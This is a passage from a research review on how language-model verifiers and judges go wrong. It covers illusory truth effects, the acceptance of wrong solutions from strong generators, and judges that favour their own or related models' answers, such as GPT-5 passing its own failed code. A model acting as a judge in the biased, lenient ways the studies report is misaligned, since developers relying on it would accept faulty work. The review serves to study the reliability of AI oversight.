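| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, a general tendency to rate familiar things more highly. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

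The difference between Gemma and Qwen is less certain than the averages suggest. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted Griffin and colleagues' equation to each model. At the higher of two temperature settings, repetition raised Gemma's ratings of statements in the middle of the scale by about the same amount for truth (0.87) as for importance (0.88).

There were also far fewer than 336,000 independent observations. The researchers ran each test three times and got practically identical ratings, and changing the temperature made no significant difference. Llama's rise of 0.10 is therefore less certain than it would be if all the ratings were independent. The other posts in the feed accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the differences between the statements. Repetition, the choice of model and the kind of rating together explained only 6%.

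A wrong answer that keeps restating its conclusion might therefore persuade some judges and not others. However, the four models were playing social media users, not checking answers, and a user might reasonably take a post's appearance in every feed as a sign that many people believe it. Developers would need to test the judge they plan to use by giving it two versions of the same wrong answer, one that states the main claim once and one that repeats it several times.

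In these experiments, as in the word-list tests, the earlier material was still in the context. GPT-3 retained nothing from one prompt to the next, so Griffin and colleagues began the second prompt with a recap of the earlier statements and ratings. They considered training the model on the statements instead, which would have changed its weights, but decided this would be more like learning facts at school than like the usual illusory truth experiment.

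For a verifier without a reference answer, the effect of repetition in training matters more than the effect of repetition in the prompt. A popular misconception may have appeared thousands of times in the verifier's training data, and neither study shows whether that makes the verifier more likely to accept it. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on false statements, varying how often each one appears, and then asking for truth ratings with none of the training text in the prompt.

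## Which wrong solutions verifiers accept

Verifiers accept many wrong solutions, especially those written by strong generators, even though wrong solutions ought to be easier to catch than wrong facts. A verifier judging a fact without a reference answer depends mostly on what it learned in training, but when judging a solution it can also work through the steps.

### When checking is easier than solving

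In a Sudoku puzzle, the player fills a grid so that no number appears twice in any row, column or box. Finding the numbers can take a long search, but in practice checking a filled grid is far easier, because it only takes one look at each row, column and box. By contrast, someone who doesn't know who wrote a novel can't check a claim about its author by examining the claim more closely.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the advantage of checking by how much a verifier improves a generator's answers. For a generator f and a verifier g, they define the generation–verification gap as:

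gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

J is the average quality of the answers, here the share that are right. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time and the MATH-500 verifier accepts 84% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones. About 62% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap between that share and J is 22 percentage points. If a verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, whatever that rate is.

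The generator produced the wrong answers here, whereas the researchers supplied them in Davidson and colleagues' measure. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap more loosely, saying that one exists whenever some method of choosing among several answers does better than a single answer. Choosing the most common answer counts as such a method, so a model can show a gap under this definition without judging any answers.

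Song and colleagues had models generate 128 answers to each question and then filter them. On factual questions from Natural Questions, filtering raised accuracy by less than one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, although the largest answered 41% of them correctly. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but the smaller models gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models couldn't reason well enough to check the solutions, even though Sudoku is easy to check.

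### Two studies with opposite answers

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models were better at checking proof steps than at writing them. The researchers had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, and kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, built on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right.

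Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps it judged correctly was larger than the share it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check.

The comparison sets a low bar, however. A model that accepts every step judges exactly as many steps correctly as it wrote correctly. The difference between the two shares is:

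share judged correctly − share written correctly = (wrong steps rejected − right steps rejected) / all steps

Suppose a model writes a solution with six right steps and four wrong ones, then checks it and rejects two of the wrong steps and one of the right ones. It has written 60% of the steps correctly and judged 70% correctly, but it has missed half the errors. The grading rule also makes checking easier, because once the model finds a mistake, it can reject every later step that depends on it.

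*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, found that models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same problems. It covered multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems.

The scoring can explain much of the disagreement over whether checking is easier than solving. If a model solves 95% of a set of problems, it has to judge more than 95% of the candidate solutions correctly before checking counts as easier. If it writes only 58% of its steps correctly, even a mediocre verifier can score higher. The same model could therefore seem better at solving than checking on easy problems, and the reverse on hard ones.

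*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models often miss a small, localised error in an otherwise correct solution. Such solutions are lures because a verifier that judges the overall quality of the work will find almost nothing wrong with them. In Hard2Verify, one mistake can make many later steps wrong, which gives the verifier more wrong steps to reject.

Despite their different conclusions, both studies found that models are better at accepting right work than at rejecting wrong work. In Hard2Verify, the weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. Older tests did not reveal this weakness. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an earlier and mostly easier set of solutions, but only 37 on Hard2Verify.

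### Convincing errors from strong generators

Song and colleagues also had models filter one another's answers, and found that the gap shrank as the generator became stronger. A stronger generator leaves fewer wrong answers to remove, and they thought its errors were also harder to detect.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with 15 models, each serving as both generator and verifier. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems covered mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning about short texts. The verifiers had no reference answers and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

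Nearly all the verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from stronger generators. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to mathematics problems and 83% of Qwen3-32B's.

Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution, and gave each generator equal weight on each problem. The difference of 51 percentage points therefore can't be explained by strong generators failing only on hard problems, where any verifier would struggle. Since the verifier was also the same, the difference must come from the solutions. This is close to a lure effect, except that the baseline is a weaker model's errors instead of unrelated wrong answers.

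Faulty answer keys may explain part of the difference. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, correct solutions are marked wrong, and strong generators produce more of them. The verifier then seems to make a mistake when it accepts these solutions. Zhou and colleagues recognised answers that matched the official one in a different form, but that would not reveal errors in the official answers.

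Their explanation is that weak generators make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong generators make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In one of their examples, Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. Of the 36 equally likely pairs, the sum is even in the 25 where both numbers are odd and the one where both are 2, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

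Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and noted that 2 plus an odd prime gives an odd sum. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including that one, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the right answer.

GPT-4o wrote that because 2 is the only even prime, the sum of Paul's and Jesse's numbers can be even only if both are odd. But the sum is also even if both choose 2. The rest of the solution follows consistently from this mistake and arrives at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the faulty argument in its assessment and accepted the answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly when judging Llama's attempt.

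To see whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors, which were contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. It found fewer in solutions by stronger generators. This fits their explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini may also have overlooked more of the strong generators' errors, as the verifiers did. A more direct test would compare how often verifiers accept wrong solutions with and without surface errors from the same generator.

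The trend held under three different prompts, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem first. It also held for two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. These models are older than today's best, so the exact rates may differ for newer ones.

Verifiers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but most did not consistently accept more wrong ones. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they may reject a correct solution when their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections on one group of hard problems.

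### Solutions from the verifier's own family

Alibaba developed both Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, which might be another reason the first accepted so many of the second's errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how well models check their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models in other families. They tested 37 models on nine kinds of task, from Sudoku to social science questions.

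Their main measure is verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and solver accuracy is the share of all the generator's answers that are right. The gain is precision minus solver accuracy, and it estimates how much accuracy would improve if the generator kept producing answers until the verifier accepted one. It is more informative than the verifier's own accuracy. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its gain is zero.

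Precision can still mislead when researchers pool it over many problems. A verifier that accepts every answer to easy problems and rejects every answer to hard ones will have high precision, but trying again won't help, because the verifier gives every answer to the same problem the same verdict. Song and colleagues' definition avoids this by averaging problem by problem. Lu and colleagues tested their measure on 144 pairs of models and found that it predicted well how much trying again actually improved results, especially with up to ten attempts.

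Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own families, but slightly fewer from other families.

Part of this pattern may reflect the strength of the generators. When a strong model checks other families' solutions instead of its own, the average generator is weaker, so it makes more errors and they should be easier to find. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 19 points if the generator is right half the time, but by only 5 points if the generator is right 90% of the time. Song and colleagues' relative gap corrects for this by dividing the improvement by the largest possible improvement.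 On that measure, the same verifier does better with the stronger generator (53% against 38%).

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when the models came from different families. This is better evidence of a bias than comparing families alone, but strong models' solutions may also resemble each other more than weak models' solutions. The measure can reflect wording as well as reasoning, and a verifier might favour text just because that text is predictable to it.

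A model may also gain little from checking its own solution because it has already corrected the errors it can find while writing it, leaving those it tends to miss. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own proofs than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini's errors were probably harder to find, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with them. Without the GPT-5 result, Gemini's performance would have suggested that it favoured its own work.

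Verifier gains were also larger for mathematics, logic and Sudoku than for questions that depend on knowledge, which is consistent with Song and colleagues' results.

### When models make the same mistakes

Two models can write similar solutions without making the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured shared mistakes directly, using multiple-choice questions. Their measure, called CAPA, is:

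CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same. Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 70% of the questions, CAPA is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option.

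Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to the same questions with the options removed. The judges had no reference answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

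These marks combine hits and false acceptances, so a judge might favour a similar model by accepting more of its right answers. Lu and colleagues' finding partly addresses this problem because it concerns wrong solutions. Goel and colleagues also note that their result is a correlation, and that proving a cause would require making models less similar without making them less capable.

In a separate analysis of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. If it continues, a judge from another developer will be less likely to catch an error that the generator can't detect.

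More recent judges, however, do not all fail on the same items. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether the work of AI agents met lists of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. For example, two judges that each erred independently on 20% of the items would share about 11% of the errors that either made by chance, so the judges' errors may be somewhat related. But a second judge could still catch many of the errors that the first one misses.

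The study also found that judges commonly erred by accepting work that met only part of a requirement and by rejecting work for lacking things nobody had asked for. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often accepted near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed strict about facts and formatting.

### Three reasons for accepting a wrong solution

A verifier may accept a wrong solution because it makes the same mistake as the generator, because it fails to find the flaw, or because it is biased toward accepting. All three causes produce the same result, but each requires different evidence to establish.

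A verifier that shares a solution's mistake will give the same wrong answer when asked to solve the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues describe an extreme case with three answer options. Suppose a verifier always solves a problem incorrectly and accepts only solutions that match its own answer. It will reject every right solution and, if the wrong solutions are split evenly between the two wrong options, accept half of them. Its average accuracy on right and wrong solutions is then 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They offer this as the reason verifiers did worse than chance on some hard reasoning questions.

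Two models often give the same wrong answer by chance when there are only two wrong options, but rarely when the answer can be any number. On open-ended problems, they usually share a wrong answer only if they go wrong in the same way. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this sometimes happens.

Being able to solve a problem doesn't ensure that a model will catch the flaw in a wrong solution to it. Qwen2.5-72B could solve the problem about Paul and Jesse, but as a verifier it followed GPT-4o's argument instead of working out the answer for itself. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both found the right answer almost every time, but their average accuracy as verifiers differed by about ten points.

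A proof may have no final answer to compare. Pandit and colleagues describe a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value. The verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the missing argument. It also accepted a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that left out a required case.

Verifiers can catch some of these flaws by spending longer on them. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high, its score for judging steps rose from 60 to 71 out of 100. A majority vote among up to 16 low-effort assessments barely helped. If the model had missed flaws at random, the vote should have corrected many of its errors, so it probably missed the same ones each time.

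A verifier that is too ready to accept solutions will accept more of every kind, including right ones and obviously wrong ones. One can estimate how much this matters in Hard2Verify by working out the underlying rates from the summary scores that Pandit and colleagues report, then calculating d′ and c from those rates.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
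| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 0.9 | −1.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more than twice as many wrong steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because it was more lenient. It was nearly as good at telling right steps from wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B was both more lenient and much worse at telling the steps apart, so a stricter criterion would not have made it a good verifier.

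The same calculation makes Zhou and colleagues' result harder to interpret. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rise in false acceptances from 32% to 83% is a shift of about 1.4 on the z scale. If its hit rate had also risen from 80% to 99%, d′ would have barely changed. Zhou and colleagues report that hit rates were mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest generators. They describe this increase as mild, but it could be large on the z scale.

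The verifier may therefore rate all of a strong generator's solutions higher by a similar amount, whether they are right or wrong. If so, it could still rank them about as well as it ranks a weak generator's, but it would need a stricter criterion to keep out the wrong ones. If instead the verifier is worse at telling the strong generator's right solutions from its wrong ones (a lower d′), a stricter criterion would reject many more right solutions. Hit rates and false acceptance rates for the same pair of models would settle which is the case.

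### What moves the criterion

Verifiers can also reject correct solutions. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) gave open models correct solutions to linear equations, written in an unusual form. The base versions of the models rejected 76% to 85% of them. Models that judged standard solutions accurately often misjudged these. A verifier that judges a solution by its resemblance to the usual one would make this mistake, and would presumably also accept wrong solutions that look standard.

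Researchers can also change a verifier's strictness by altering its internal activity. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) found a pattern in this activity that corresponds to strictness. Strengthening or weakening the pattern uniformly made a model better at either detecting errors or confirming right steps and worse at the other, as one would expect from moving a criterion.

The context can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models judge solutions from ProcessBench, some fully correct and some containing an error. In one condition, the context included an exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then done a repair task. In the control condition, it included an exchange of the same length that involved no checking. The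 solution and the instructions for judging it were the same in every condition.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri report that the earlier exchange reduced rejections of correct work, which they call "false alarms", by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control. The reduction appeared in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings of the instructions.

They also compared the results with those from an empty context, which let them separate strictness from discrimination. The table gives the acceptance rates for their main wording, and the d′ and c calculated from them.

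| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.5% → 84.3% | 9.2% → 9.5% | 2.2 → 2.3 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 76.8% → 80.3% | 9.9% → 11.5% | 2.0 → 2.1 | 0.28 → 0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 30.9% → 37.4% | 3.1% → 4.3% | 1.4 → 1.4 | 1.18 → 1.02 |

The criterion (c) moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and the change remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. (Mazaheri and Mazaheri treat an error as the thing to detect, so in their paper a rise in c means more leniency.) No change in discrimination (d′) remained significant after correction. Discrimination may still have changed, because most of the estimated changes in d′ were slightly positive, and the smallest change the test could detect was twice as large for d′ as for c.

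In this experiment, some of the extra leniency corrected a bias towards answering no. All three models had this bias, and Ministral rejected more than two-thirds of the right solutions. One of the researchers read 50 of these rejections and judged 41 plainly mistaken. Average accuracy on right and wrong solutions rose in all 15 combinations.

A developer who uses the verifier as a filter might still be worse off. The share of accepted answers that are right increases only if hits rise by a larger proportion than false acceptances. Ministral's hits rose by about a fifth, but its false acceptances rose by more than a third. If one candidate in ten is right, this share falls from about 53% to 49%. It falls similarly for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and barely changes for Qwen3.6-27B. The increases in false acceptances are small in absolute terms, so these differences are uncertain, but they show how average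 accuracy can rise while verifier gain falls.

One possible explanation for the shift is that a model continues the pattern of the earlier exchange, so approving one solution makes it more likely to approve the next. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested this with exchanges in which the model had examined a faulty solution. Ministral became even more lenient, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The results for the two Qwen models were less clear, and the researchers do not claim to have found a single cause.

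The effect also survived when the two Qwen models reasoned at length, although they then rejected far fewer right solutions to begin with. The effect may not apply to every verifier. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two Gemma models at the outset because rewording the instructions barely changed the models' verdicts. One of these showed no clear effect of the earlier exchange, and the other became slightly stricter.

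## Whether predictable text wins a judge's approval

Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong solutions when those solutions resemble their own. One possible reason is that judges rate text more highly when they find it easy to predict, as people can mistake fluency for truth. Several studies have found that judges favour predictable text, but none has established that predictability itself makes them accept wrong answers. In most of these studies, the judge chooses the better of two answers. A slight preference can decide a close choice but still be too small to make a wrong answer meet the judge's criterion for acceptance.

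### Log-probability and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a token the model was certain of and falls further below 0 the more surprising the token is. Perplexity turns the average over a whole text into a single number:

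perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T)

Here T is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_T are their probabilities. Suppose an answer's four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The mean log-probability is −0.83 and the perplexity is 2.3, so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Replacing the last token with a more common synonym that has a probability of 0.6 lowers the perplexity to 1.5.

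A sentence can be predictable because of its wording or because of what it claims. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" might be predictable to a model judge because the words are plain, or because that mistake appeared often in its training data. In the second case, the judge has learned the wrong capital, and rewording the sentence won't correct the error.

Perplexity also does not fully determine a judge's verdict, since a model can accept an answer that it would hardly ever write, as Gemma 2 9B did with "Volvo Buses".

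### Familiarity or self-recognition

The familiarity hypothesis for judges goes back to Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025, first released in 2024). They wanted to explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. They took conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same message, and had eight models judge the same pairs.

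GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own reply. Neither reply was wrong, so this was a difference in taste and not a false acceptance.

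Wataoka and colleagues then compared the perplexities of the two replies in each pair. Most of the judges they could test favoured the reply with the lower perplexity, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own replies about as often as they chose other models'. They concluded that judges favour familiar text, and favour their own because it is familiar. They couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, so the judge with the strongest self-preference is missing from this analysis. They later found the same tendency in several Llama models. Two other studies from 2024, by Stureborg and colleagues and by Oi and colleagues, also linked judges' scores to how likely the judges found the text.

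Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng proposed a different explanation in 2024, that judges favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. They found that models with more self-preference were also better at picking out their own writing. The two explanations are hard to separate, because low perplexity is one sign a model could use to recognise its own text.

### When the better answer is also the more predictable one

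Predictable text may simply be better. Spelling mistakes, garbled sentences and irrelevant remarks are hard to predict, and a judge should mark them down. Strong models may also write text that is more predictable and more often right, so a judge that scored only quality would still seem to favour low perplexity.

Errors in people's votes can make a fair judge look biased too. Suppose GPT-4's reply is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the worse reply 10% of the time. They will vote for GPT-4 in 820 pairs and for the other model in 180. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 50% of the votes against it, because half of those are mistakes. On Wataoka and colleagues' measure, its bias would be 0.49, compared with the 0.52 they found for GPT-4.

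This objection is weaker against their perplexity results, because it would hold there only if judges such as Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, were better than people at telling good replies from bad ones.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions with checkable answers instead of relying on votes. They found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, largely because those answers are better. But judges still tended to favour their own answers when these were objectively worse. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions.

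### Judges and their relatives

A judge may also favour other models from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had one judge from each of four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers by models from the same four families. No judge saw its own answers. Each judge compared answers to 194 prompts for six pairs of families, in both orders of presentation, for a total of 9,312 judgments across the four judges.

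Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's lift was also 7.6 points, and the average over all four families was 6.7. Controlling for human raters' preferences did not reduce the effect. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge not biased at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

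Answers from a judge's own model family were much easier for it to predict. The mean log-probability per token was −0.69 for these answers and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to a regression, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In a comparison that would otherwise be evenly split, the judge would favor its own family's answer about 57% of the time with the first coefficient and about 53% with the second.

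Awuni and colleagues point out that this does not mean predictability causes 61% of the preference. Coefficients in this kind of regression can shift when a variable is added, even if that variable has no causal effect. Predictability is also closely tied to model family. If two related models share a belief, each will find the other's statement of it both predictable and convincing, and the regression will attribute some of the shared belief's effect to predictability.

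In 55.4% of cases, the judges also picked a different winner when the two answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, so the true preference for relatives may be larger than 6.7 points.

### Judges that pass their own failed work

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured false acceptance directly. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged whether each answer met a set of requirements, one at a time. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each requirement was that the code pass a certain test, so running the code showed whether each judgment was correct. The table gives the share of failed tests that a judge marked as passed.

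| Judge | Its own failures accepted | Other families' failures accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the best programmer of the twelve, so its failures may have been harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to accept its own failure. Repeating an error would explain this well. GPT-5 presumably wrote the faulty code by mistake, and it may make the same mistake when it works through the code again as a judge.

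On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1. A judge has fewer chances to repeat a mistake in reasoning on these checks.

Pombal and colleagues also tested the familiarity hypothesis on the nine judges whose perplexities they could compute. They sorted the answers each judge saw into four groups by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each group. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should fall to about 1 when the judge's own answers are compared with equally predictable ones. In the lowest-perplexity group, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench (a set of medical conversations) and 0.94 on IFEval.

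This is fairly weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a judge's own answers could still be the most predictable in the group, and the LiveCodeBench figure is imprecise (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative.

Pombal and colleagues next asked the judges which answers were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. On IFEval, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09. The researchers read this as support for self-recognition, but the influence could run the other way, because a judge may be more likely to identify code as its own if it has rated that code correct.

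Self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked requirements one by one. Most results in this literature come from paired comparisons, so they may overstate how much a model's preferences affect its yes/no verdicts as a verifier.

### The same text with a different label

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether telling judges who wrote something changes their scores when the text stays the same. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so there was no writing style to recognise. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

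Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of this came from differences in quality, since the judges broadly agreed on which models chose well. Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges whose ratings mostly fell on two neighbouring scores. The average advantage was then 0.003 points.

They then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label "your own" raised the average score by about 0.4 points, regardless of the selection's actual source. All ten judges gave higher scores under that label.

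The text's predictability can't explain the change in score, because only the label differed. A belief about authorship is therefore enough to change a judge's score. But verifiers don't usually get such labels, and the experiment doesn't show that they form the belief without them. The unlabelled results suggest that they didn't here, although a simple classifier could correctly identify the model behind a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. Chae and colleagues also measured scores on a matter of taste, where no selection was wrong.

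### Answers in other languages

Many judges favour answers in English. This might be because they favour low-perplexity text, since models have usually read far more English than any other language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* with translated exam questions. They paired a right answer with a wrong one, sometimes in different languages, and told the judges to ignore the language.

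The correlation between an answer's relative perplexity and M-Prometheus-14B's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity would account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more strongly when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding language to a regression that already included perplexity improved its predictions, most of all for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

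Perplexity therefore doesn't fully explain the preference for English, but it may explain more than these figures suggest. Zhou, Luo and colleagues had to rewrite the answers in each judge's usual style before measuring their perplexity. They note that this added noise, which would make perplexity look less important. Perplexity is also hard to compare between languages because models split some languages into many more tokens than others.

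### Keeping the error and changing the words

A cleaner test would take a wrong answer, keep its claims, change only the wording, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. The three explanations make different predictions about how often the judge should accept the reworded answer:

| Explanation | Its own wrong answer, made less predictable | Another model's wrong answer, made less predictable | Another model's wrong answer, in the judge's style |
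|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Less often | Less often | More often |
| Self-recognition | Less often, if the change hides who wrote it | No change | More often |
| Shared error | No change | No change | No change |

None of the studies here ran the full test, which requires both measuring the change in perplexity and counting false acceptances. Mahbub and Feng (2025) came closest in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. They had judges compare their own answers to questions about long passages with other models' answers, and looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. They then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. People who compared 500 of the answers before and after the change found no difference in quality.

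The table shows how often four of the judges preferred their own wrong answer and how often they could identify their own answers in general.

| Judge | Preferred its own wrong answer | Identified its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73% → 66% | 8% → 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72% → 69% | 76% → 73% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71% → 68% | 67% → 66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39% → 36% | 46% → 43% |

Changing two words reduced self-preference by about 3 to 7 percentage points, but most of the preference remained. Shared error alone does not predict this reduction. Mahbub and Feng attribute it to weaker self-recognition, partly because the same changes had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

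Familiarity could produce the same pattern. Replacing a word usually raises a text's perplexity more for the model that wrote it than for other models, and some detectors of machine-written text rely on this difference. Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity, so their result doesn't favour either explanation. Mistral's result is hard to explain by self-recognition, because its self-preference fell the most even though it hardly ever identified its own answers to begin with.

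Their next experiment is harder for the familiarity hypothesis to explain. They had each judge paraphrase the other model's right answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This should have made the right answer more familiar and reduced the judge's preference for its own wrong one, but the preference grew. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once style no longer separated the answers, the judges chose the one they agreed with, which is close to the shared-error explanation. The judges might also have paraphrased badly, since they were restating an answer they judged wrong.

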